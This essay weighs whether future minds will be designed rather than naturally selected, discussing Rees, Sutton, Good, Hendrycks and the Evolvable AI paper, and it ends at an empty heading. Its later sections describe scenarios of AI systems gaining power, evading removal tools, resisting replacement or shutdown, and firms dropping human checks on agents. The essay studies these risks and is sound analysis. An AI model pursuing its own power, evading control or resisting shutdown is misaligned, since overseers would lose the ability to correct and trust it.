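# Technological rather than Darwinian evolution: whether future minds will be designed, and whether humans could understand them

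## What natural selection, design and comprehension mean here

Martin Rees, a British astronomer and former president of the Royal Society, holds that the minds that succeed humanity will come from deliberate design rather than natural selection, that they will change at the speed of technology, and that humans will be unable to comprehend them. In *Deep Time And The Far Future*, Rees notes that the Sun has about six billion years of fuel left, more than it has burned so far. That leaves ample time for posthuman evolution, meaning the rise of descendants or creations of humanity that differ from us as much as a new species would. He expects that evolution to run at a "much accelerated rate" through genetic modification and machine intelligence. In an interview with the Academy of Achievement, he said that life that spreads beyond the Earth will change through "intelligent design by the creatures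 themselves", by which he means engineering, not the religious doctrine of that name. In *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future*, Rees (2015) supposes that non-biological brains may reach insights as far beyond human imagining as string theory is beyond a mouse.

That makes three claims: that future minds will be designed rather than produced by natural selection, that they will change at a technological rather than a Darwinian pace, and that humans will not be able to comprehend them. Any of these could be true while the others are false.

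Whether minds are designed, how fast they change and whether other minds can understand them are separate questions. A civilisation that rebuilt its own brains only after a hundred thousand years of cautious trials would be changing by design, but slowly. Natural selection can be fast when the things it acts on copy themselves quickly. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, describes test-tube experiments by the biologist Sol Spiegelman and colleagues in which RNA molecules doubled in number every minute and better copiers displaced worse ones, without anyone designing them. Natural selection has also already produced minds that other minds cannot follow, since a mouse will never understand a physicist's string theory. Aircraft are designed and improve quickly, yet the people who build them understand them well. Showing that technology changes faster than biology therefore does not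 show whether humans could understand what it produces.

These ideas also appeared separately in history. The English writer Samuel Butler, then living in New Zealand, published *Darwin Among the Machines* as a letter to a Christchurch newspaper on 13 June 1863. He observed that machines advance with "gigantic strides" compared with the slow progress of animals and plants. He argued that usefulness to people plays the role among machines that natural selection plays in nature, and that machines would one day hold "the real supremacy over the world and its inhabitants". Butler thus anticipated the speed of technological evolution and something close to its mechanism. But he did not find these future rulers hard to understand. He pictured them as calm, free of envy, and about as kind to humans as humans are to horses and dogs. He also saw a gap in his account, since machines would still depend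 on people to reproduce them. More than a century later, the physicist J. Doyne Farmer and the lawyer Alletta Belin addressed this gap in *Artificial Life* (1991). They expected a new class of artificial organisms within fifty to a hundred years. Humans would at first edit the organisms' "genomes", meaning their blueprints or program code, for commercial ends, as carmakers already do with the blueprints of cars. Later, the organisms could gain control of their own genomes.

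### Selection, foresight and what lies between

Natural selection has a compact definition. The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions:

1. Individuals in a population differ from one another (variation).
2. The different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates (differences in fitness).
3. Offspring resemble their parents in what makes for that success (heredity).

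Where all three hold, the population changes. The eye is an example. Some animals have a light-sensitive patch of skin that is slightly more cupped than their neighbours' patches, so they can tell more exactly where a shadow is coming from. They escape more often and leave more young, which inherit the cupped patches. Over many generations, the cup deepens, its opening narrows and a lens forms. The biologists Dan-Eric Nilsson and Susanne Pelger estimated that going from a flat patch to a camera-type eye would take about 364,000 generations. *Exploring the Tempo of Eye Evolution through a Web Interface Application*, a later check of their model, supports the figure in a preliminary analysis but cautions that the model covers only the geometry of an isolated eye and leaves out the nerves that make it useful. Nothing in the process anticipates an eye, so each small change has to benefit the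 animals that have it right away.

The conditions for natural selection are very general. Lewontin notes that they require no particular mechanism of inheritance and no particular reason why some variants do better. Culture would therefore serve as well as genes for passing on traits. Selection can occur even without scarcity, as when two strains of bacteria have more broth than they can use but one divides sooner than the other. The RNA experiments show how strong the effect can be. When a chemical interfered with copying, the ordinary molecule doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0 minutes. At those rates, the ratio of mutant to ordinary molecules grows more than a thousandfold in forty minutes.

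Philosophers have since corrected the wording. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) notes that fitness itself need not be heritable, although Lewontin's 1970 version required it to be. If tall individuals have more offspring and height is heritable, the next generation will be taller, even if height brings no advantage from then on. The paper also considers two types whose individuals each split into two, type A after one day and type B after two. Each individual leaves two offspring, so a simple headcount finds no difference in fitness. But A grows by a factor of 2 per day and B by a factor of √2, so after ten days one A has become 1,024 and one B has become 32. Fitness is therefore best treated as the rate at which a variant leaves copies or descendants. This also applies to machines, whose makers can choose how short each generation is.

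In design, by contrast, an agent predicts what a change will do before making it. In the passage from *On the Origin of Species* that Darwin Online reproduces, Darwin compares the eye to a telescope. He grants that "the highest human intellects" perfected the telescope by long effort, then asks whether it is presumptuous to infer that the eye came about in a similar way. The designer of a camera lens knows how glass of a given curvature bends light, calculates where the rays will meet, and rejects thousands of shapes before anyone grinds a piece of glass. Rejecting a bad shape takes only a little arithmetic, whereas in the evolution of the eye, animals with bad variants died or lost their young.

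Foresight also permits larger steps. Every intermediate eye had to serve the animal that had it, whereas a lens designer can discard the old layout and start again. A designer can also copy a good coating from a competitor, while vertebrates have never been able to copy the octopus retina, which has no blind spot. In *The Selfish Machine*, a paper on how far natural selection can explain the development of AI, Boudry and Friederich give both features as reasons why technological change departs from the textbook Darwinian case. Engineers can make large changes because they understand their systems well enough to predict the effects, though far from perfectly. They also share improvements across lineages, so lineages merge as well as branch.

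Designed things can still undergo selection. The lenses in a camera shop differ, some sell better than others, and next year's models resemble the ones that sold. They meet all three of Lewontin's conditions, although a designer planned every one. Boudry and Friederich observe that the conditions don't specify where variants come from or who or what selects among them, so foresight can enter at either point. A dog breeder chooses among puppies that vary by chance, while a lens company plans its variants and then sells them in a market that nobody controls. Boudry and Friederich think that foresight in the choosing has greater consequences, because it determines what the process selects for. Godfrey-Smith also allows selection to act on variation that is already "directed", though he adds that selection may then explain less of the outcome.

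Taken literally, Rees's "design, not selection" is a false choice, since a population of designed minds could meet Lewontin's conditions. The defensible version of his claim is that foresight will account for most of what future minds are like, and blind survival for little of it. That is still a substantial claim, and it could be wrong.

Lamarckian inheritance, named after the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, lies between the two. It passes on improvements that an individual acquired during its life. The stock example is a giraffe that stretches its neck and has longer-necked young as a result. Biological traits are not inherited this way, so someone who trains her eyes to pick out faint stars will not have children who are born able to do it. But workshops do pass on skills this way. If a lens grinder stumbles on a better polish, the apprentices learn it that week, even if no one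 foresaw it or understands why it works. Lamarckian inheritance therefore requires no foresight, but it lets each generation start with the improvements its parents acquired.

Farmer and Belin regard human culture as Lamarckian in this sense and give two reasons for its speed: people transmit what they have acquired directly, and they innovate by "conscious design rather than random guessing". These are separate advantages, though Farmer and Belin call both Lamarckian. In their updated giraffe example, the giraffe decides that longer necks would be good for its offspring and genetically engineers them, which this report counts as design. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, distinguish the two advantages. In their mathematical model, Lamarckian individuals learn and pass on what they have learned. In what they call agent-directed evolution, individuals also generate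 several variants of themselves, test them, keep the best and decide how hard to search.

### Machines that design machines

An AI system that can design other systems can help to build a better one, which then helps to build the next. This is usually called recursive self-improvement. The comparison between an eye and a camera lens doesn't help here, because neither can take part in designing its replacement.

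The British statistician I. J. Good made the classic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge quoted the passage at length in *Technological Singularity*, but thought Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequences.

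Good's argument supports the first step fairly well. If people could build the machine, and it is a far better designer than they are, it should be able to improve on their work, including itself. But the definition implies nothing about the tenth step. Improvements may become harder to find faster than the machines become better at finding them, in which case progress would level off. Good gave no rate of improvement, and his dates were too early. He thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would exist before the end of the twentieth century.

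*The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) describes the same plan in plainer terms: build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, scale it up to that of a baby and then of a baby Newton, educate it, teach it how it is built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine. In this earlier paper, Good raised a different difficulty, that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself with something better. He suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing.

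Good's chain also may not meet Lewontin's conditions. If one machine builds one successor and then retires, there is no population and so no variation to select from. Good ultimately wanted only one such machine, under the control of the United Nations, because he feared that several might come into conflict. Selection can operate when there are many machines and many candidate successors, as in most present-day systems. Lo and Zhao cite the Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025, in which AI agents rewrite their own code, test the resulting variants and keep the successful changes for later generations. This process is recursive self-improvement, but it also meets Lewontin's conditions of variation, differential success and heredity.

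### What might escape comprehension

The claim that people could not comprehend a mind may mean that they could not understand what it produces, how it works inside, or what it wants.

Rees's mouse comparison is about a mind's products, the insights that would be out of reach however much anyone knew about the brain that had them. But a surprising product can still be easy to understand. Good gives the example of an early theorem-proving program that had to show that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. It compared the triangle AOB with BOA, the same triangle read in the opposite direction. The sides match and so do the angles, which completes the proof. A schoolchild can follow this proof, though Good thought some of these machine proofs were better than anything their programmers would have come up with.

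People can check a machine's answer without understanding its inner workings, just as a photographer can judge a picture without knowing how the lens corrects for colour. In a note to the same essay, Good proposed that we tend to credit a machine with a "judgement" when its designers do not fully understand the logic of its decision. He expected such cases to arise in machines that learn by reinforcement, from reward and correction. In 1965 he thought his own theory of the brain would partly explain the first ultraintelligent machine, but machines would design its successors, and "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" People may also understand how a program works but not why its answer is true, as when it settles a question by checking a million cases with a rule anyone can state.

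Rees warns that a machine might have goals "utterly orthogonal to human wishes". Such goals could conflict with ours and still be comprehensible. Good's selfish machine has a motive that everyone recognises. Lo and Zhao model a related failure, in which an agent improves itself against a wrongly specified target. The more it searches, the faster it settles on the wrong behaviour, even while its measured performance rises. People who inspected the target could see exactly what had gone wrong. An aim would be incomprehensible in the stronger sense only if humans lacked the concepts to state it, which is not true of either example.

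Predicting something is also different from understanding it, and people often understand afterwards what they could not have predicted. Nobody looking at a light-sensitive patch on an early animal could have predicted the human eye, but anatomists today can explain in detail how it forms an image. Rees told his interviewer that life beyond the Earth would evolve "in ways we can't predict". He may well be right, but humans might still be able to understand the results.

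## The case that design will replace natural selection

Rees has argued for design in essays, talks and interviews for at least ten years, and the same four premises recur:

1. The Sun is less than halfway through its life, so humans are not the end point of evolution.
2. Genetic modification and machine intelligence can change minds far faster than natural selection can.
3. People who settle beyond the Earth will have strong reasons to redesign themselves, and regulators on Earth will be too far away to stop them.
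4. Inorganic minds need neither gravity nor an atmosphere, so they can live and build in open space.

Martin Rees calls the process that follows natural selection "secular intelligent design" because the designers are people and, later, the things people have made. Mind Matters' *Noted Astronomer Envisions Cyborgs on Mars* (2018) quotes him calling this "a fundamentally new development" after three and a half billion years of natural selection. Daniel Faggella writes in *Martin Rees*, the introduction to an interview released in August 2025, that Rees expects artificial minds to build their own successors.

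The first premise starts from the Sun's lifespan, which astronomers know roughly. A species that appeared partway through that lifespan has no good reason to think it is the final stage of evolution. Rees cites Darwin's remark that no living species will keep its "unaltered likeness" into the distant future, but that is also true of species that die out without descendants. Billions of remaining years make a posthuman future possible but don't guarantee it. Rees accepts this, and told the Academy of Achievement that the world could "end with a bang all too soon", which would rule such a future out.

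The second premise starts from the observation that biologists already edit genes and engineers improve machines every year, and forecasts that these tools will go on to remake minds. Rees supports the forecast by arguing that chemistry and metabolism limit the size and power of organic brains, perhaps to about what humans have now, while "no such limits" constrain computers. However, computers have limits of their own, and the brain is still more energy-efficient. It runs on about 20 watts. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 interview, the AI researcher Khurram Javed estimated that just storing a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) would probably take more power than that with current memory chips. He expects the gap to close in five to ten years.

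Rees (2017), in *Curtains For Us All?*, explains the third premise most fully. He suspects that people on Earth will want to regulate genetic modification and cyborg technology "on grounds of ethics and prudence". Pioneers on Mars would be beyond those rules and living somewhere far harsher than the South Pole, so they would have both the freedom and the motive to re-engineer their descendants, and perhaps to download themselves into machines. Rees told Nautilus, a science magazine, that they would become a different species "within a few hundred years".

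This is the most speculative of the four premises, and Rees's other views weaken it. He thinks robots can do all the science in space and that people will go only for adventure. The founders of the posthuman era would then be a few thrill-seekers who would have to raise children and practise advanced genetics in a place where staying alive is hard. If machines improve as much as he expects over the next fifty years, they may well overtake humans on Earth before any settler has grandchildren. The argument doesn't need Mars, though, because machines alone would be enough for design to replace natural selection.

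As for the fourth premise, machines can work without air or much gravity. Rees mentions the New Horizons probe, which used 1990s technology to send back sharp pictures of Pluto. We can only guess whether minds would choose to live in space, and Rees says only that they "may prefer" zero gravity for building very large structures.

Rees also argues, in *Why First Contact Could Be With Artificial Life*, that natural selection favoured aggression but that designed successors "need not be aggressive or expansionist". This is reasonable, since a designer can leave a trait out. In Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*, he and the astrophysicist Mario Livio go further and write that posthuman evolution "will not involve natural selection". None of the four premises supports this, because they concern where new variants come from and how quickly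 they arise. Designed things can still compete, as camera lenses do.

### How Rees's dates have changed

Rees's estimates of when inorganic intelligence will overtake humans have hardly changed. In *Why Alien Life Will Be Robotic* (Nautilus, 2015), he wrote that it "may be only one or two more centuries" away. His essay on first contact, which the SETI League last updated in October 2024, gives the same figure, as does his article with Livio. In his 2017 talk, he reported that some people expect the change within a century and others within a few hundred years. In his 2018 book *On the Future*, quoted in the New Statesman (2022), he had "zero confidence" that the dominant intelligences "a few centuries hence" would have any emotional resonance with us. The nearest he comes to a shorter timescale is a remark quoted in The Marginalian (2017) that more intelligent species "might even appear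 quite soon".

His confidence has shifted a little. In 2015, he wrote that the products of technological evolution "will surpass" humans by as much as we surpass a bug. In the essay on first contact, he wrote that they "could surpass" us by as much as we surpass slime mould, and in the article with Livio he used a comb jelly for the comparison.

Rees's forecast stayed the same after large language models arrived, so it doesn't track progress in AI. His argument doesn't require it to, because it is about the very long run. He observes that the timescale of technology is less than a millionth of the time ahead. The Sun has six billion years left, and a millionth of that is 6,000 years, so the change could take nearly 6,000 years instead of two centuries and still fit his description. His argument therefore gives little guidance about the next fifty years.

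### Sutton's age of design

Richard Sutton is a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error from rewards. He reaches a conclusion close to Rees's without relying on the life of the Sun or on settlers in space. His slides *Creating Human-level AI*, from about 2014, divide the history of life in two. In the "Age of Replicators", which began about 3.7 billion years ago, the most prominent things on Earth are those that replicate themselves. In the "Age of Design", which he says begins with the arrival of AI, they are designed things. Sutton (2025) returned to the theme in *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design*, his first large public talk after winning the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing.

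Sutton explained the distinction between replication and design in *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He uses "replicate" to mean copying something without really understanding it. Parents can have an intelligent child without knowing how intelligence works. People who understood intelligence could change it deliberately, "in different ways and at different speeds". The AIs they made would design further AIs, and eventually there might be no replication at all. Sutton considers this shift to design the fourth great stage of the universe, after the formation of stars, the formation of planets and the origin of life.

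Part of this case rests on observation, since buildings, tools and computers are products of design and cover much of the planet. The claim that people understand the intelligence they are building is much more doubtful, and critics reply that engineers train present systems rather than design them. Sutton's preferred method makes the difficulty worse. In the slides, he contrasts design with "meta-design", in which people supply only general principles and learning algorithms and leave computation and data to determine the rest. He judges meta-design more successful in the long run, but a meta-designer can understand how a system learns without understanding what it has learned.

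Copying would also continue. Sutton told Patel that every child has to learn about the world from the beginning, whereas a digital mind could learn once and pass on a copy "as a starting place", which he called "a huge savings". In a world run that way, minds would be copied far more than they are in ours, but if Sutton is right, copying without understanding would end.

### Tegmark's stages and Moravec's children

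The physicist Max Tegmark classifies life by what it can redesign. According to expanding.mind's *Life 3.0*, a summary of his 2017 book, Life 1.0 evolves both its hardware and its software, Life 2.0 learns its software, and Life 3.0 redesigns both. Hardware means the body, including the brain, and software means knowledge and skills. Bacteria are Life 1.0. Humans are Life 2.0 because they can learn a new language but cannot give themselves a larger memory.

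Tegmark's test is whether a being can redesign itself, while Sutton's is whether the maker understands what it makes, so the two can give different answers. If a company trained a system whose workings nobody understood, and the system then improved its own code and chips by trial and error, it would count as Life 3.0 but would not belong to Sutton's age of design. Rees's Martians are also hard to classify, because they would redesign their bodies but still have children in more or less the usual way.

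The roboticist Hans Moravec compares the change to children succeeding their parents. In *Mind Children* (1988), he predicted that intelligent robots would inherit human culture instead of human genes and would develop free of the slow pace of biological evolution. Humans would benefit from their work for a time, then fade away like ageing parents whose children have left home. Sutton similarly suggests that people could see AIs as "our offspring" and be proud of them. The comparison makes the replacement of humans sound normal, since all parents are succeeded by their children. But parents don't usually expect the next generation to end their species, and the comparison depends on a kinship between humans and AIs that many people would dispute.

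Moravec and Sutton expect the succession to happen. Tegmark's three stages are only a classification, which would be valid even if nobody reached the third. In his book, he treats the outcome as open, with present choices leading to either flourishing or extinction. About human-level AI, he claims only that physics does not forbid it.

### Sutton's four steps

Sutton offers an argument where Moravec offers a picture. He told Patel that "succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable" and gave four steps:

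1. No government or organisation gives humanity a unified, dominant point of view, and there is "no consensus about how the world should be run".
2. Researchers will eventually "figure out how intelligence works".
3. They "won't stop just with human-level intelligence" and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, it is inevitable that "the most intelligent things around would gain resources and power".

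He called all four "clear and sure to happen". Earlier that month he had presented them at a conference in Shanghai as tenets of realistic forecasting, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). Patel accepted every step of the argument and its conclusion.

The first step is true today, but the argument needs it to stay true for as long as succession takes. It also needs disagreement about how to run the world to mean that nobody can stop AI development. Governments have made narrower agreements without a shared vision. In 1987, countries on both sides of the Cold War signed a treaty to phase out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. AI would be harder to stop because it is worth far more to whoever keeps making it, but the first step shows only that stopping it would be difficult.

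The second step is a fairly strong extrapolation. Sutton argues in his slides that if people are biological machines, scientists will eventually reverse-engineer them. He was less certain in the slides than he is now. Asked whether AI would inevitably happen if it is possible, he answered no, because humanity might destroy itself first, and put the probability of AI happening at "say 90%". He also gave a 25% chance of human-level AI by 2030, 50% by 2040 and 10% for never. If the second step has a probability of 90%, this argument can't support the conclusion with more than 90% confidence, even if the other steps are certain. If each of the four steps had an independent probability of 90%, the probability that all four hold would be about 66% (0.9⁴).

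Succession might not need the second step. People could build machines more capable than themselves without working out how intelligence works, much as breeders improved cattle for centuries without knowing about DNA. Sutton doubts that today's language models will surpass people, because they imitate people and do not learn from their own experience. But if such systems did surpass us, succession would happen without an age of design in his sense.

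The third step is well supported. Nothing marks human-level ability as a natural stopping place, and machines passed it years ago in some fields. Patel's example is AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players and then lost to its successor, AlphaZero. Sutton argues in the slides that designers can use materials evolution never had and can escape what he calls local minima. These are designs that no small change would improve, even though a very different design would be better. Good's intelligence explosion could level off without weakening Sutton's case, which requires only that machines end up well above human level.

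The argument depends most on its fourth step, which has the least support. Humans do dominate less intelligent animals, but the most intelligent humans rarely rule the rest. Sutton told Patel that most people have no influence over who controls atomic bombs, and hardly anyone would explain that by their intelligence. Power also depends on law, property, numbers and an agent's goals. Sutton describes a learning machine's reward as "arbitrary", so a very intelligent machine could in principle pursue goals that leave people in charge.

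The best support for the step is an argument that also appears in Tegmark's book. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so capable agents with very different aims will all tend to acquire them. Power is therefore likely to drift towards machines wherever they act for themselves. The argument is weaker where machines act for owners who keep the proceeds and can replace the machines.

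At a 2023 panel in Toronto, Google's Blaise Agüera y Arcas questioned the way people link intelligence with dominance. According to Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he said there are "virtually zero instances" in history of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. This doesn't refute the fourth step, since a group can lose power without dying out. Sutton agreed with Agüera y Arcas and said he aimed to develop approaches that avoid dominance.

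The conclusion is also broad, because it counts "augmented humans" as successors. If a surgeon with a memory implant qualifies, succession is very likely and not especially dramatic. But augmented people who still have children in the ordinary way remain replicators in Sutton's sense, so all four steps could be true, and succession could follow, even if most minds were still born rather than designed.

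### Whether humanity could choose not to build successors

None of these arguments shows that people are obliged to go ahead. Nayef Al-Rodhan (2026), in *Artificial Superintelligence, Sentience, and Singularity*, warns that humans may be the first species to engineer the end of its own primacy, and the last with "the opportunity to choose a different path". Rees tends to pass over this choice when he writes that people disagree about the "rate of travel" and not the direction, since people who agree about the direction can still decide to stop.

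Sutton's first answer is that people won't be able to stop the development of human-level and superhuman AI. In his slides, he argues that economic incentives push steadily towards it, and that nobody is likely to forbid or control it because there is "too much value, too many independent actors". The falling price of computing supports his case. He shows a chart by Moravec in which the computer power that $1,000 buys doubles every 18 months. At that rate, computing that costs $1 billion today would cost about $10 million in ten years and $100,000 in twenty. A ban that now has to restrain only a few rich companies would eventually have to cover every university department too. Governments could slow the fall in price by restricting the supply of chips, but they would have to keep doing so.

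Rees answers that some people will be beyond the reach of regulation on Earth, and for that reason he expects the posthuman era to begin on Mars. But a Martian settlement would probably depend on supplies from Earth for a long time, which would give Earth's governments a good deal of influence over it. In Carnegie Council's *On the Future* (2018), he made the step from "possible" to "will happen" more generally, worrying that "whatever can be done will be done somewhere by someone". He was speaking of biological and cyber threats, where a single person may be able to cause a disaster. But creating a successor to humanity may take many people working for years, so others would have time to notice and object.

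Over very long periods, the step becomes more plausible. If a worldwide ban has a one in a thousand chance of collapsing in any given year, the chance that it collapses at some point is about 63% over a thousand years and more than 99.99% over ten thousand. Over billions of years, almost any ban would fail. This assumes, however, that the yearly risk of collapse never falls towards zero and that civilisation lasts long enough for the ban to fail. A small yearly risk of extinction also adds up, so extinction could come before the ban collapses.

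Sutton also argues that people shouldn't try to control AI. At the Upper Bound conference in 2025, he described calls to pause AI, align it with people's goals and limit its computing power as forms of "centralized control". BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* reports that he found the arguments for controlling AI "eerily similar" to those for controlling people, and preferred "decentralized cooperation", in which agents with different goals work together for mutual benefit. He told Patel that it is "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go the way one wants, because others will want something else and conflict will follow.

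This is a reason not to prevent succession, so it has no bearing on whether succession will happen. It also fits poorly with the claim that succession is inevitable. An attempt at control could do harm even if it were bound to fail, but much of the urgency of opposing a pause comes from the belief that a pause might work. Sutton (2026), in *The future of AI*, conflates the two claims when he suggests that people should embrace AI if its arrival is an inevitable stage in the history of the universe. Something can be inevitable, as ageing is, without being worth embracing.

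In a related objection, Patel said that a Russian in the early twentieth century might have agreed that the tsar was governing badly and still have wanted to know what kind of change was coming before supporting a revolution. Patel suggested giving AIs good values without trying to plan their lives, as parents do with children. Sutton asked whether there are any values that everyone accepts, but he largely agreed with the approach and added that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". His four steps make no provision for that. They are meant to hold whatever most people want, and the first depends on people disagreeing.

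## The case that selection will continue among designed minds, and the domestication reply

Rees and Sutton expect designers to decide what future minds are like. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, expects competition to decide it, often against the designers' wishes. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Hendrycks points out that people predicted eclipses before they understood gravity. He thinks we can likewise predict some traits of future AIs without knowing how engineers will build them, provided we know which kinds will spread. His argument runs as follows:

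1. AI systems differ from one another, since companies use different models and give them different goals and limits.
2. Developers copy the systems that do well and build new versions from them.
3. Some systems spread further than others because they are more useful to whoever runs them.
4. Competition among companies and among countries wears down safety measures, so the designers' intentions have less and less influence on which systems spread.
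5. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and AI development lacks the conditions under which it sometimes produces cooperation.

He concludes that the most influential AIs will be selfish, meaning they will pursue their own ends with little regard for humans. Few people dispute steps 1 to 3, which amount to Lewontin's conditions, so the disagreement is about steps 4 and 5.

### Why competition might favour selfish AIs

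Hendrycks supports step 4 with an invented case. One company tells its AI agents not to break the law, while a rival tells its agents not to get caught. The rival's agents can do everything the law-abiding ones can and can also profit from breaking the law, so they tend to earn more, and other firms adopt them. Firms also drop human checks that slow their agents down, especially after months without a visible mistake. TIME's *Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI*, a popular version of the argument, describes a chief executive who sees cautious competitors fall behind, hands over one decision after another, and ends up in charge only in name.

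Having more options helps an agent only if using them brings a net gain. Suppose an illegal shortcut earns $1 million and carries a 10% chance of a $5 million fine. The expected gain is $500,000, so an agent that takes it does better than one that obeys the law. If the fine is $20 million, the shortcut loses $1 million on average, and competition favours the law-abiding agent. Hendrycks accepts this, and regulation is among the remedies he considers. His case is strongest for harms that courts rarely detect or that no law yet forbids.

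Step 5 relies on what biologists know about altruism. As Boudry and Friederich summarise Hendrycks's reasoning, animals evolve to help others mainly when the others are relatives or are likely to return the favour. Advanced AIs would not be our relatives and would need few favours from us. But this overlooks an important favour people can do for an AI, which is to copy it. As long as people decide which AIs to copy, an AI that pleases them will leave more copies than one that doesn't.

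Hendrycks also argues that selection could work very quickly on AIs, because its effect depends on the number of generations, not years. A variant that starts as one in a million and leaves 1% more copies per generation than its rivals will make up half the population after about 1,400 generations. That would take about 35,000 years with human generations of 25 years, but only 58 days with a generation every hour. If people train, test and release each generation, and manage four a year, it would take about 350 years. In Hendrycks's story, the very short generations arrive after humans have handed over the development of AI, so they cannot explain why humans would hand it over.

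For contrast, he describes a future in which one trustworthy laboratory discovers how to build human-level AI and sells it so cheaply that nobody bothers to compete, so its researchers' intentions shape nearly every AI. He finds this too optimistic. He and Sutton therefore both assume that no single authority will control AI. Sutton welcomes that as decentralised cooperation, while Hendrycks thinks it will reward the least scrupulous.

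### Evolvable AI and the breeder's loss of control

Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry developed the biological side of the argument in *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* on 20 April 2026. Müller studies the evolution of viruses, Steels founded the AI laboratory at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, and Szathmáry is a theoretical biologist who wrote *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995) with John Maynard Smith. In the abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, they call AI evolvable if its components, learning rules and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. They think such AI may emerge soon. Unlike Hendrycks, they do not claim that natural selection is already at work on AI systems.

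Their central distinction is between breeder and ecosystem scenarios. In a breeder scenario, humans set the criteria for success and control reproduction. The Brighter Side's *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* gives the example of AutoML-Zero, in which short programs made from basic mathematical operations evolved until they had rediscovered core ideas of machine learning. People had decided what the programs should be good at. In an ecosystem scenario, nobody sets the criteria, and whatever copies itself best becomes common. Parasites that nobody had written evolved this way among the self-copying programs in Tierra, a digital world from the early 1990s.

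Evolvable AI would also have advantages that animals lack. An agent that discovered a better way of searching a database could write the method into the files from which its successors start, which is Lamarckian inheritance. It could take code from an unrelated system. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares this to bacteria that acquire resistance to an antibiotic by copying genes from a different lineage. A language model might even work out which abilities it needed in order to spread and then look for code that provides them, in which case it would be designing its descendants.

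None of this requires great intelligence. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an account from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, cites the rabies virus, which manipulates the behaviour of mammals without having a brain. The three researchers therefore consider evolvability a more important threshold than human-level intelligence. They also expect that an efficient self-replicator would sooner or later divert resources that humans need. That would follow if the replicator kept growing and nobody could cut off its supply of computers and electricity, but at present people own and maintain both.

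Their most useful point is that any imperfect attempt to control an evolving population selects for the ability to evade control. Suppose a million copies of a rogue program are running, and one in a thousand can hide from the tool that removes them. Each sweep deletes 99% of the copies that can't hide. After one sweep, about 11,000 copies remain, and 9% of them can hide. After a second, about 1,100 remain, and 91% can hide. The two sweeps have removed about 99.9% of the copies, but the tool is now nearly useless against the rest. The researchers therefore want humans to have absolute control over how AI systems reproduce. Their proposals include requiring human approval before any system deploys itself and recording where each modification came from.

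They also warn of a new major transition in evolution, a rare event that changes what evolves, as when single cells joined into multicellular organisms and began to reproduce as a whole. They see early signs of one in teams of AI agents that work as a unit and in new ways of passing on modifications. According to The Brighter Side, however, they accept that AI has not crossed two thresholds, since people still maintain the systems and deployment rules still prevent open-ended evolution. Szathmáry was less cautious in his own statement to the press, warning that evolvable AI may "replace or at least dominate humans" if people fail to act.

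### How Darwinian the development of AI is

In a paper replying to Hendrycks, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but think that this settles very little, because a process can meet them and still differ greatly from the evolution of animals. To describe the differences, they use Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*. Godfrey-Smith treats each relevant property of a population as a dimension, so each population has a position in a "Darwinian space".

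One dimension is how faithfully parents pass on their traits. Another is how smooth the fitness landscape is, meaning whether a small change in an individual usually makes a small difference to its success. A third is how far success depends on the individual's own features. If lightning kills half a herd of deer, the survivors lived because of where they were standing, and their young will be no better at avoiding lightning. Populations that score well on all of these are paradigm cases of Darwinian evolution. Finches whose beaks gradually adapt to the local seeds would be close to the paradigm. Boudry and Friederich's marginal cases include empires, which grow at different rates but have no clear offspring, and most computer viruses, which multiply but do not mutate.

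They place AI some way from the paradigm, partly because nobody knows where its variation will come from. Cells make at most about one uncorrected error per ten billion letters of DNA copied, so most copies of a three-billion-letter genome would contain none. Across a large population, though, those few errors provide plenty of variation for selection to act on. Computers normally copy files exactly, so most differences between AI systems will come from training and deliberate changes.

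Borrowing across lineages also moves AI away from the Darwinian paradigm. When every company can adopt a useful technique in its next model, the technique's success no longer depends on that of the lineage that produced it. Large leaps have a similar effect, since a population that jumps to a new design does not move gradually across a fitness landscape. But Boudry and Friederich give the most weight to foresight, which lets designers steer the process.

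These are good reasons to doubt that AIs will acquire the instincts of animals merely because they meet Lewontin's conditions, but not to think that AIs will be safe. Boudry and Friederich say that the point about leaps holds even when self-improving AIs make the changes. An AI that carefully redesigned itself so that nobody could switch it off would be far from the Darwinian paradigm and very dangerous. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry see borrowing and deliberate improvement as reasons for alarm because both speed up change. Foresight leaves less for blind selection to explain, but whether it protects people depends on who has it and what they want.

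### Domestication and going feral

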